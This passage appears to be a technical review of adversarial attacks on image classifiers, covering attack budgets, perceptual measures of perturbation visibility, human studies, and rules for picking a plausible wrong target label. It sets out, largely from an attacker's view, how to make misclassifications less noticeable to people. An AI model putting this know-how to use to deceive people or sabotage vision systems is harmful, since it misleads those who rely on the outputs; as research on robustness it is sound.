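
A minimum-norm attack suits estimating how far each image is from the boundary. One run per image also gives an estimate of the network's accuracy at every budget, because an image at distance 0.3 can be perturbed into a misclassification at any budget of 0.3 or more. A fixed-budget attack suits measuring the network's accuracy within a set budget, or generating many adversarial examples for training. It can use the whole budget, so it doesn't have to find the nearest part of the boundary.

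The better attack can therefore depend on what the tester wants to know. On a CIFAR-10 network that Finlay and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, iterated FGSM fooled 54.9% of images within a budget of 8/255, and LogBarrier fooled 48.1%. But to fool 90% of the images, iterated FGSM needed a budget of 0.138, while LogBarrier needed 0.096.

Scionis and colleagues argue that testing at one budget is misleading even for comparing networks. When they changed the budget from its standard value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the L2 ranking. All ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

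As an alternative, they divided a limited number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks and compared this combination with AutoAttack on 13 networks that they had not used to choose it. In the L2 norm, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13 networks with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at a single budget. In the L-infinity norm, the combination did so on 10 of the 13 with 12,000 passes. The L-infinity differences were small, as AutoAttack scored 98.3% to 99.7% and the combination scored 99.1% to 99.9%. The scoring may also favour the combination, because the reference distances come from the same pool of attacks.

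The two families are also becoming harder to distinguish. The attack in this pool that begins with the boundary-step formula is a version of Auto-PGD, which was originally a fixed-budget attack.

An attacker who wants both a small change and a particular wrong label needs a targeted minimum-norm attack. Cinà and colleagues ran every attack untargeted, so their ranking may not hold for targeted attacks.

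## Measuring how noticeable the altered image and the wrong label are

An attacker who has produced the target label still needs to know whether a person would notice the altered image or the wrong label. Researchers usually measure the image perturbation with the L2 or L-infinity norm and assume that a smaller perturbation is harder to see. Most studies record only that the label changed, not how noticeable the error is.

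### What pixel norms leave out

Neither the L2 norm nor the L-infinity norm depends on where in the image the changes are. Randomly shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels would leave both norms the same, but it could turn a faint smudge into scattered specks.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, list four factors that affect whether people see a change:

- **Texture.** People notice noise more easily on a smooth area, such as a clear sky, than on a textured one. A 3-by-3 block changed by 100 of the 255 steps stands out on a smooth part of a photograph and is hard to find in a textured part.
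- **Brightness.** In the formula they use, the smallest noticeable change is 3 steps against mid-grey, 6 against white and 20 against black.
- **Colour.** Human eyes are most sensitive to green and least sensitive to blue.
- **Strength.** Perceived strength grows with the logarithm of physical strength, so each doubling of a change adds about the same amount to how strong it looks.

Two perturbations with equal norms can therefore look very different. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that tiny rotations and shifts are almost invisible but can have large norms. An extreme case is a 224 by 224 pixel picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes every value by the full range, which gives an L2 norm of 388.

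### How large a change people notice

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested how well people could tell altered ImageNet photographs from the originals. Online workers saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other picture for a second, then said whether the two were the same or different. As a check, some pairs were identical, and workers called 4.1% of those different.

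The table shows how often people called the altered pairs different. Each attack ran with a small, a medium and a large limit on its changes. The L2 limits are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 7% (2 steps) | 11% (4 steps) | 39% (8 steps) |
| L2 noise | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) |
| Shifting pixels slightly | 8% | 17% | 37% |
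| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

At the small limits, people noticed the noise only slightly more often than they imagined a difference between identical pictures. Boundary steps on ordinary networks are much smaller than these limits. DeepFool's median L2 perturbation on an undefended 50-layer ResNet was 0.31, about an eighth of the smallest L2 limit here. Early-stopping PGD needed only 1.42 on average, even when aimed at the least likely class. An attacker with full access to an undefended network can therefore usually hide the change to the image, and the label is more likely than the image to reveal the attack.

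The comparison is not exact, because Laidlaw and colleagues computed each perturbation against a network trained to resist that kind of attack. Perturbations against such networks tend to have more recognisable structure, so people may find them easier or harder to see than ordinary noise of the same size.

### Weighting changes by how visible they are

If attackers knew how visible each change was, they could build that into the boundary step. The squared L2 norm is $r^\top r$, which counts every pixel value equally. Replace it with $r^\top M r$, where the matrix $M$ gives more weight to changes that people notice. The least visible perturbation that reaches a flat boundary is then

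$$r = \frac{m_t}{g_t^\top M^{-1} g_t}\, M^{-1} g_t .$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary boundary step. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 2.0 and $g_t = (4, -3)$. Suppose the second pixel is in a smooth area, where a change looks twice as large.

| Step | Change in pixels | L2 length | Largest change | Visible length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boundary step | (0.32, −0.24) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
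| Weighted step | (0.44, −0.08) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The weighted step is larger in both norms but less visible, because it makes most of the change where people are less likely to see it. Real measures of visibility are more complicated than a fixed matrix, but attacks that use them also make larger changes that are less visible.

**Colour distance.** In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) replaced the L2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look to people. In their example, random noise of up to 15 steps is visible on a bright green patch when added to the green channel, but not when added to the blue channel.

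They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, using the Inception v3 network. The last column combines the colour differences of all the pixels.

| Attack | L2 length | Largest change (steps) | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| Carlini–Wagner with colour distance | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| Iterated FGSM | 2.51 | 1.6 | 318 |

A different attack performs best on each measure. Iterated FGSM has the smallest maximum change but by far the largest colour difference, because it changes nearly every pixel a little.

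Zhao and colleagues used no human raters, and their attack minimises the same quantity that the last column reports, so these numbers do not show that people would notice the changes less. They expect colour distance to help little when perturbations are already small, and more when the attacker wants a high-confidence wrong label, which takes a larger perturbation. In an untargeted test where a wrong label's logit had to exceed the true label's by 40, using colour distance reduced the colour difference from 242 to 136. Colour distance helps least in smooth areas with dull colours.

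The low-frequency part of an image contains its broad shapes and shading, while the high-frequency part contains edges and fine texture. In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) penalise changes to the low-frequency part. With the wavelet they use, this is equivalent to replacing each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average in both the original and altered images, then comparing the two. If a perturbation raises two diagonally opposite pixels in a block by one step and lowers the other two by one step, the average stays the same and the penalty is zero. Raising all four pixels by one step gives a perturbation with the same L2 and L-infinity norms, but the whole change is low-frequency.

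On ImageNet, SSAH changed the low-frequency part of images by an average of 0.06 in the L2 norm, compared with 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, although SSAH's total perturbation was larger (1.81 against 1.51). The comparison is unfair to the older attack, because it was run with a confidence setting of 40, which pushed images well past the boundary. SSAH without the penalty is a better baseline. Adding the penalty cut the low-frequency change from 1.05 to 0.06 and the total perturbation from 2.34 to 1.81.

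The penalty is zero for a fine checkerboard, even on a clear sky, where people are most likely to see it. In practice, however, Luo and colleagues found that the perturbations gathered around edges and complex textures. Their attack is designed to make changes to the image hard to notice, but its untargeted version could easily produce an absurd label because it moves the image's features towards those of the least similar image in the same batch.

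**Deep features.** Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to two pictures. At each position in each layer, it scales the channels' responses so that together they have length 1. It then divides each layer's responses by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one long list, $\psi(x)$. The distance between two pictures is

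$$d(x, x') = \|\psi(x) - \psi(x')\|_2 .$$

For small perturbations this is approximately $\|J_\psi r\|_2$, where $J_\psi$ is the Jacobian of $\psi$, so $J_\psi^\top J_\psi$ replaces $M$ in the weighted step. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a step of this kind that increases misclassification the most for a given LPIPS distance. Computing it exactly requires inverting a very large matrix, so they approximate it with five rounds of a standard iterative method.

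In one study, the average LPIPS distance for each attack and limit had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. The study used AlexNet to compute the distances, but even an untrained network matched people's judgements better than the L2 norm did. The correlation is between averages over many pictures, so LPIPS may be less accurate for any single picture.

LPIPS may also be less accurate for attacks designed around it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested two attacks that limit LPIPS distance directly. With the same limit of 0.5, people said the two images differed in 9% of pairs from the first attack and 27% from the second. Part of the gap may come from the first attack using less of the allowed distance. The 27% is far above the 4.1% for identical pairs, although they describe the second attack's images as imperceptible.

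An attack that minimises LPIPS distance will tend to find pictures for which LPIPS underestimates the visible change, because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines whether invisible changes can cause errors in such measures.

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared fifteen measures of image quality with people's average ratings in a database of adversarial images. A little more than half agreed well with the ratings. The best was Most Apparent Distortion (MAD), with a correlation of about 0.97. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images* (Dai, 2026) uses a MAD score of 30 or less as a rough sign that an adversarial image looks unaltered. An attacker could use a cut-off like this to count an attack as successful only if it changes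 the label and keeps the score within the cut-off.

Ratings depend on what the raters see and what they have to decide. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers saw each altered picture beside the original for two seconds, then scored its quality from 1 to 5. A picture can score well on quality and still look different from the original. Both this test and Laidlaw and colleagues' showed people the original, which the victim of an attack would not normally have. Seeing the original makes the changes easier to notice, but the short viewing times make them harder to notice.

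### When a small change alters what the picture shows

A low score on any of these measures helps the attacker only if the picture still shows the same thing. If an attack made a mixing bowl look like a glass of eggnog, the label "eggnog" would be correct.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that perturbations within commonly used limits can change what people see in an image. They altered handwritten digits to look like different digits, without changing any pixel value by more than a set amount. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new digit.

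| Largest change allowed | Made by an algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People almost never disagreed about the unaltered digits. Of 100 such digits, 98 got the same label from everyone.

The result is a problem for defences designed to keep the label the same under any change within a fixed limit. One defence came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy on test digits would stay at or above 87% under any change of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label remains the right one. On the handmade digits, the defended network's labels matched people's labels only 12% of the time.

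Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm left the goldfinch plainly recognisable. A small L2 change can entirely remove an object that fills only a small part of a picture. Tramèr and colleagues also cite experiments in which L-infinity changes of 25 steps reliably misled people labelling the small CIFAR-10 pictures.

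Replacing the norm with a better distance can't fully solve this. If some distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

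This is mostly a theoretical worry for attacks on undefended networks. A change of 0.4 is 102 on the 0–255 pixel scale, whereas typical boundary steps on ImageNet change pixel values by less than 1 on average. It matters more for attacks on networks with strong defences, where the perturbation has to be larger.

### How wrong a label is

Three kinds of measure can estimate how wrong a label would seem: its rank in the model's original predictions, its distance from the true label in a hierarchy of concepts, and people's judgement.

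**Rank.** The rank of the target class in the model's original predictions is

$$\operatorname{rank}_t(x) = 1 + \text{the number of classes } k \text{ with } z_k(x) > z_t(x) .$$

The original label has rank 1. In the running example, "eggnog" has rank 2 if no other class scores between it and "mixing bowl". Rank takes almost no computation and depends on the particular photograph, so it can reflect an unusual angle or a confusing background. But it relies on the network's measure of similarity, and a network can rank a class highly for reasons that would not occur to a person. Rank also doesn't show how similar the classes are. The second-ranked class might be a near-identical breed of dog or only the closest of 999 poor matches.

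**Distance in WordNet.** WordNet is a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, from general ones such as "organism" down to specific ones such as a breed of dog. ImageNet takes its classes from it. The Wu–Palmer similarity of two classes $a$ and $b$ compares the depth of their deepest shared ancestor, $s$, with their own depths:

$$\operatorname{Wup}(a, b) = \frac{2 \times \operatorname{depth}(s)}{\operatorname{depth}(a) + \operatorname{depth}(b)} .$$

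If two classes are both at depth 13 and their deepest shared ancestor is at depth 12, their similarity is 24/26, or 0.92. If that ancestor is at depth 5, the similarity is 10/26, or 0.38.

The score depends partly on how finely WordNet divides a subject. Two classes at depth 5 with a shared parent at depth 4 score only 0.8, although they are as close in the hierarchy as the pair that scored 0.92. Scores also tend to be high. Mopuri and colleagues found that half of all pairs of ImageNet classes score above 0.4, so 0.46 is ordinary. Only 5% score above 0.7, their threshold for a similar meaning.

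WordNet also ignores appearance, so Mopuri and colleagues added a measure of visual similarity. It is the cosine of the angle between the two classes' templates in the last layer:

$$\operatorname{Vis}(a, b) = \frac{w_a^\top w_b}{\|w_a\|_2\, \|w_b\|_2} .$$

About 95% of class pairs score below 0.1. The four networks tested gave similar values, so the measure does not depend heavily on the choice of network. Unlike rank, the measure is the same for every photograph of a class.

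The third option is to show people the picture with its label and ask whether the two agree, as Liu, Jiang and Jiang did for LabelFool. This is the only direct measure of label-space imperceptibility, but it is slow and expensive, and the answers depend on who takes part and what they are told.

### Where ordinary attacks land

Mopuri and colleagues ran seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They first measured how far each attack pushed the original label down the network's ranking of labels. DeepFool almost always just swapped the top two labels and never pushed the original label below third place. PGD and the version of iterated FGSM that aims for the least likely class pushed it much further down.

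This result reflects where the attacks stop more than how wrong their labels are. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the old and new classes have nearly equal scores, so the old label almost has to rank second. PGD keeps going, which pushes the old label's score far below the new one's, even if the two classes are closely related. It is more informative that DeepFool's new label usually ranked second before the attack.

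The measures of meaning and appearance compare the old and new labels directly. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack generally caused the least confusion on both measures, and FGSM and PGD caused more. Among attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, the one that aims for the least likely class caused the most semantic confusion, as expected.

Universal perturbations, which add the same noise to every picture, produced wrong labels that were further in meaning from the correct ones than those produced by attacks tailored to each picture. They tend to push all kinds of pictures into the same few labels, so the label has little to do with the picture. When Mopuri and colleagues applied one such perturbation to all 50,000 validation photographs, GoogLeNet's predictions covered only 17% of its classes.

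Meaning and appearance sometimes disagree. The table shows some pairs of labels that GoogLeNet confused.

| Labels | Visual similarity | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing bowl and eggnog | 0.25 | Photographs of eggnog usually contain a bowl |
| Yurt and alp | 0.14 | Similar outline, with sky and landscape around it |

In two other DeepFool examples, the old and new labels had Wu–Palmer scores of only 0.35 and 0.46, but visual similarities of 0.17 and 0.23. The pair that scored 0.46 was brain coral and jackfruit, which both have a bumpy surface. In both examples, the new label had ranked second before the attack.

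An attacker who used only WordNet would reject "jackfruit" as a label for a picture of brain coral, while one who used only rank or visual similarity might accept it. The better choice depends on the observer. The label might convince someone who glances at a close-up of the surface, but not someone who can see fish swimming past. Mopuri and colleagues found that such cases were uncommon and that the top-ranked labels were usually similar in both meaning and appearance.

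In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied adversarial examples that are made with one network and fool another. They used PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven networks, including two vision transformers, and started from 19,025 photographs that all seven classified correctly. This produced 289,244 examples that fooled a second network.

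In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was among the second network's original top five predictions for the photograph. The top five includes the correct label, so in most cases the error was one of only four wrong labels for that photograph, out of 999. In about 60% of cases, it was one of the top two wrong labels.

The wrong labels were also often close in meaning to the correct ones. The table shows how often the wrong label was in the same group of animals as the correct label, and how often a wrong label picked at random would be.

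| Group | Classes in group | Stayed in group | Random wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The high figure for canines partly reflects the many dog breeds in ImageNet, which give an attack more chances to produce another dog label. But cat images also received another cat label about half the time, over 40 times as often as chance would predict, with only 12 other cat classes available. Manufactured objects stayed within their groups less often than living things, so an attacker who doesn't choose the wrong label will get a plausible one less often for a mixing bowl than for a spaniel.

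Ozbulak and colleagues found the same pattern for every network and both attacks, and they question whether such near misses should count as successful attacks. Two features of their experiment probably increased the number of near misses. They stopped each attack as soon as the image fooled a network, which favours labels just across the boundary. They also recorded the label from the second network, although they had attacked the first directly and it would often have given the target class.

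The altered images may have been easy to spot. Ozbulak and colleagues let PGD change each pixel value by up to 38 steps because they wanted many examples to transfer. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed 39% of alterations when the limit was 8 steps. Some of the 289,244 examples may therefore have looked obviously noisy, even though nobody would question their labels.

### What a study of plausible labels has to control

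The automatic measures can't determine whether a person would notice a wrong label. A study that asks people directly has to control for at least their expertise, their viewing time, and whether they know to look for errors.

People's expertise affects which wrong labels they can detect. A study without any dog breeders, for example, would underestimate how easily an expert would notice the wrong terrier breed. Researchers can test each participant's knowledge beforehand with unaltered pictures and report results for experts and non-experts separately. They should also allow "I don't know this word" as an answer, because someone who accepts "yurt" without knowing what a yurt is has not judged whether the label is plausible.

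People take in more of a picture the longer they see it. The studies of altered images described so far gave people between one and three seconds. People also need time to read the label, and they may miss an error such as "jackfruit" for brain coral at a glance but notice it when they look for longer. Testing the same pictures at different viewing times would show how quickly the label stops being convincing.

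The instructions given to participants may matter most. People who are told that some labels are wrong will search for mistakes in a way that someone sorting holiday photographs would not. To imitate ordinary use, researchers could give participants another task, such as sorting labelled pictures into albums, and ask afterwards whether anything seemed wrong. Each person can be asked only once, because the question puts them on guard, so the study needs many more participants. The share of wrong labels also matters, because if half are wrong, people will soon become suspicious whatever their instructions.

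The study also needs correct labels for comparison, just as Laidlaw and colleagues needed identical pairs. Suppose people reject the label "eggnog" for 20% of pictures of mixing bowls. The wrong label hardly stands out if they also reject "mixing bowl" for 15% of the same pictures, but it stands out clearly if they reject "mixing bowl" for only 1%. Some of the supposedly wrong labels may be correct, since a mixing bowl can have eggnog in it.

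The researchers should show each label with both the original and the altered picture. If people reject "eggnog" equally often with either picture, the label is causing the rejections. If they reject it more often with the altered picture, visible noise may have made them suspicious. The researchers could not tell these two causes apart if they showed only the altered pictures.

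## Choosing a target class close in meaning to the true one

Most of the attacks described so far either take the target class as given or accept any wrong label. Liu and colleagues designed LabelFool to choose the target deliberately, so that a person who sees the picture with its wrong label is unlikely to notice the error. The attack has two stages:

1. Use a probability model to pick a target class that is similar to the picture's true class.
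2. Move the picture towards that class in feature space.

Liu and colleagues report that people noticed LabelFool's wrong labels much less often than those of other attacks. Its image quality and success rates were similar to those of leading attacks. The first finding is based on human judgements rather than a similarity score, but it compares whole attacks, so it doesn't show how much the probability model contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the method of moving the image fixed and change only the rule for choosing the target.

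If $y$ is the picture's true class, the ideal target for this kind of attacker would be

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \neq y}\ P(\text{a person accepts label } t \mid \text{picture } x) .$$

Attackers can't ask people how plausible each of the 999 wrong labels is for every photograph, so they need a measure that a computer can calculate. The table lists the main candidates, along with two rules that ignore plausibility or favor implausible labels.

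| Rule | Target class | Depends on the picture | Depends on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any class, with equal probability | No | No |
| Second choice | The wrong class with the highest score | Yes | Yes |
| Least likely | The class with the lowest score | Yes | Yes |
| WordNet neighbour | The class closest to $y$ in WordNet | No | No |
| Similar weights | The class whose last-layer weights are most like those of $y$ | No | Yes |
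| Frequent confusion | The class that the network most often confuses with $y$ | No | Yes |
| Similar name | The class whose name is closest to that of $y$ in a language or image-text model | No | No |

### Rules that use the network's scores

A random target is seldom plausible, because only about 5% of ImageNet class pairs pass the threshold that Mopuri and colleagues set for similar meaning. Random targets are more useful for measuring how an attack performs on a typical target.

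*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) gives formulas for the second-choice and least-likely rules. With $L_k(x)$ for the cross-entropy loss of class $k$, they are

$$t_{\text{second}} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} L_k(x) , \qquad t_{\text{least}} = \arg\max_{k \neq y} L_k(x) .$$

The loss falls as the logit rises, so these are the wrong classes with the highest and lowest logits.

The class a network ranks second is often a plausible label for the image, and the attacker can read it off the network's output. DeepFool usually reaches this class without being given a target. When Mopuri and colleagues attacked 800 pictures of 117 dog breeds, attacks fitted to each picture often only changed the predicted label from one breed to another. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) aims its training attacks at the second-ranked class, partly to avoid "label leaking", in which a network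 learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte object to choosing targets by the network's scores because the ranking can depend on incidental details, such as a second object in the picture, a background pattern or an error in the dataset's labels. Two photographs of the same class can then get different targets for no obvious reason, which makes tests hard to interpret and compare. This matters less to an attacker, who needs only one convincing label for one picture. If a photograph shows a dog on a couch, the network's second choice might be "studio couch", which would be a poor target for a standard test but a good one for deceiving a person, since the picture does contain a couch.

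The second-choice rule has another weakness when the network is already wrong. Suppose it labels an Eskimo dog "malamute". The formula excludes only the true class, so the target is "malamute", which the network already predicts. If the attacker excludes the current label instead, the target might be "Eskimo dog", and a successful attack would correct the error.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely rule to produce mistakes that a person would spot at once, such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

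*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) has a similar aim but does not fix a single target. Its attack, FilterFool, groups labels by meaning and excludes any wrong label from the same group as the original. An attacker who wanted plausible errors could reverse this rule and accept only wrong labels from the original group. This would be easier than aiming for one particular label in the group, because the attack could use whichever was closest.

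### Rules that compare classes

The remaining rules compare the classes themselves, so every photograph of a mixing bowl gets the same target. Filus and Domańska (2024), in *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks*, proposed choosing the most similar class for an easy test and the least similar for a hard one. They measured similarity with WordNet or the network's weights. Their institute's code, *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of deep networks* (2023), offers three versions, based on the weights, Wu–Palmer similarity, and the length of the path between two classes in WordNet.

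When a target class is chosen using WordNet, people can check the reason for the choice, such as "both are terriers". But someone first has to match every class to the right WordNet entry. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) had to do this in *Semantic Depth Matters* for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. For example, WordNet's default meaning of "plate" was not the dish in the pictures.

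Many classes also tie in similarity. If ten terrier breeds sit at the same depth under the same parent, each is equally similar to the other nine on both WordNet measures. The program must then break the tie, perhaps by taking the first breed in its list, even if another looks much more like the dog in the picture. Filus and Cruz-Duarte point out that ties are especially common among distant classes, where many pairs share only a very general ancestor. This makes WordNet less precise at finding the least similar class.

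**Last-layer weights.** The weight rule chooses the class whose template $w_t$ makes the smallest angle with $w_y$, which means the highest visual similarity as Mopuri and colleagues measure it. This similarity has a simple connection to the logits. Suppose that all templates have the same length, the constants $b_k$ are zero, and a picture's features point exactly along $w_y$. Then

$$\frac{z_t(x)}{z_y(x)} = \frac{w_t^\top w_y}{\|w_y\|_2^2} = \operatorname{Vis}(y, t) .$$

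The visual similarity between "mixing bowl" and "eggnog" is 0.25. For an idealised picture of a mixing bowl, "eggnog" would therefore get a quarter of the logit of "mixing bowl", and a class with a similarity of 0.05 would get a twentieth. In effect, the weight rule selects the class that the model would rank second for such a picture. A real picture has features of its own, so the model may rank a different class second.

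Filus and Cruz-Duarte reject weights as a common standard because different networks organise the classes differently. Mopuri and colleagues found that four networks agreed closely, with the similarity between two classes having an average variance of only 0.0006 across networks. These findings are compatible because a variance of 0.0006 means a standard deviation of about 0.024, which is small on a scale that goes up to 1 but large enough to affect the order of the classes. About 95% of the similarities are below 0.1, so many differ by less than 0.024, and the classes could easily rank in a different order from one network to another.

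Attackers can also measure how similar two classes are by counting how often a network confuses them on ordinary pictures. Filus and colleagues make a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, then convert each row to proportions. They average the two proportions for each pair of classes, one for each direction of confusion, to get a single similarity score.

Averaging how often a network mistakes each of two classes for the other can hide a large difference between the two rates. Suppose a network labels 20% of eggnog pictures "mixing bowl" but only 2% of mixing-bowl pictures "eggnog" (invented numbers). An attacker who wants a mixing bowl labeled "eggnog" needs the 2% rate, not the 11% average. There are also few mistakes to count. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a network that gets 80% of them right makes about ten errors per class, and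 most of the other 999 classes never appear among them.

An attacker without labelled pictures could use a network's weights to guess which classes it confuses. To test how well this works, Filus and colleagues made one graph of how similar the classes' weights are and another of which classes the network confuses. They grouped similar classes, kept only the strongest links that connect each group, and measured what share of the links in one graph also appeared in the other. The graphs matched better for networks whose strongest links joined classes with a very specific common ancestor in WordNet. They measured errors on ordinary pictures, so the match might be different for adversarial ones.

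**Class names.** Filus and Cruz-Duarte wanted a rule that needs neither WordNet nor the attacked network. They gave each class name, such as "school bus", to a pretrained model and recorded the name's embedding, $e(c)$. The most and least similar targets are then

$$t^+ = \arg\max_{k \neq y} \cos\bigl(e(y), e(k)\bigr) , \qquad t^- = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \cos\bigl(e(y), e(k)\bigr) .$$

Two of the three models, BERT and TinyLlama, were trained on text alone. The third, CLIP, was trained on pictures with captions, but here it too was given only the class names. This method produces few ties, and the tester can store the targets in a table and reuse them for any network with the same classes.

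### How much the target changes the success rate

Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested these targets on three ImageNet networks: EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and a version of the 50-layer ResNet. The pictures came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They used five attacks:

- FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack;
- the momentum iterative method (MIM), which repeats FGSM's step but also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps;
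- simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at random and comparing the network's outputs.

When WordNet similarity was used to choose targets on EfficientNetV2-B0, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the target label for 30% of pictures with the most similar class as the target, and for 4% with the least similar. PGD succeeded on about 100% of pictures in both cases. Across all attacks and networks, the average success rate was 55% for the most similar targets according to CLIP and 39% for the least similar.

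PGD and MIM nearly always succeeded, so including them raises both of these averages and makes the choice of target look less important. The last two columns of the table give averages for only the other three attacks, across the three networks.

| Source of targets | Most similar, all attacks | Least similar, all attacks | Most similar, three weaker attacks | Least similar, three weaker attacks |
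|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 56% | 44% | 27% | 7% |
| CLIP | 55% | 39% | 26% | 1% |
| BERT | 48% | 41% | 14% | 3% |
| TinyLlama | 46% | 40% | 11% | 2% |

For the weaker attacks, success often depended on the choice of target. With targets chosen using CLIP, these attacks succeeded about 18 times as often when the target was the most similar class as when it was the least similar. PGD and MIM averaged between 96% and 99% success with every source of targets.

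The most similar targets from CLIP and WordNet were about twice as easy to reach as those from the text-only models. CLIP may do better because it learned from image captions, so its embedding of a name may reflect what the thing looks like. WordNet did worst at finding hard targets, perhaps because its distant classes often tie in similarity.

Most targets were probably within reach of Carlini and Wagner's attack despite its low success rate, because the attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size and PGD reached the same targets on the same networks. More likely, the attack ran for too few steps or put too much weight on keeping the perturbation small. If so, the difference between 30% and 4% shows that similar targets are easier to reach, but not how much closer they are.

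None of the five attacks takes boundary steps, so the results don't show how well a targeted DeepFool would do with the same targets.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte's printed formula for the targeted success rate has a reversed sign, so it counts the failures, the images whose new label differs from the target. The reported results must be success rates, because the paper describes PGD as a strong attack with a rate near 100%. Mopuri and colleagues proposed counting a targeted attack as successful if it produces a label close to the target, but their formula has a similar error and gives 1 when the two labels are dissimilar.

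That more lenient definition suits an attacker who wants any plausible label, since missing the target matters little if the picture ends up with another believable one. Filus and Cruz-Duarte's results show that attacks miss in different ways. With the most similar WordNet target on EfficientNetV2-B0, FGSM changed the label of 91% of pictures but produced the target for only 27%. At least 64% therefore got a wrong label that the attacker had not chosen, and some of those may have been absurd. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the label of 29% and hit the target on 30%. When it failed, it almost always left the original label in place, so there was no wrong label for anyone to notice. (The target rate can be higher than the change rate only if the network had already given some pictures the target label before the attack.)

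Filus and Cruz-Duarte also measured how far each new label was from the true one in the network. They ranked the classes by how similar their weights were to those of the true class, then rescaled the rank so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the most distant class. If every picture had received the nearest wrong label, the average would have been about 0.001. With the most similar targets, the average was 0.12 for WordNet, 0.13 for CLIP, 0.19 for BERT and 0.22 for TinyLlama. Some of this distance comes from attacks that produced a label other than the target, and the rest comes from targets that are close to the true class in meaning but have weights that are not close to its weights.

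They could separate these two causes by comparing the target with the true class directly, without attacking any images. The most similar targets according to TinyLlama were again the furthest from the true class, while those from CLIP and WordNet were the closest. An attacker with access to the weights could therefore compare sources of targets before making any adversarial examples.

The study shows which targets attacks reach more often, but it did not ask people to judge any labels. LabelFool's human study tested what people notice. A target that attacks reach often can still give a label that people easily notice is wrong, and the reverse can also happen.

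### When the network, language and human eyes disagree

An ordinary classifier learns from pictures and their labels, with no information about which labels are related, so it can treat two classes as similar only because of what their photographs have in common. WordNet relates classes by meaning and contains no information about appearance. People use both appearance and meaning, and can also separate an object from its surroundings.

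Brain coral and jackfruit are close for GoogLeNet but not in WordNet, while other classes are close in meaning but far apart in the network. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with attacks aimed at targets chosen for their meaning. Such an attack may fail with a small perturbation budget because the target class may not be near the original in the network's feature space, so the researchers also tried an L2 budget of 2.5 instead of 1. In one version with the larger budget, they labeled each altered image as half its original class and half the target class to account for the size of the perturbation.

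GoogLeNet also treats "yurt" and "alp" as similar, but a person who knows that a yurt is a round tent would be unlikely to mistake one for a mountain, even if the outline and scenery were similar.

To find out what connects two classes $y$ and $t$ in a network, Filus and colleagues look for the pictures of $y$ whose features align best and worst with the template of $t$. If the yurt picture that best matches "alp" shows a small tent in front of a mountain range, the landscape probably explains the similarity. An attacker who can choose the picture as well as the label could use the same search to find a photograph that already looks somewhat like the target.

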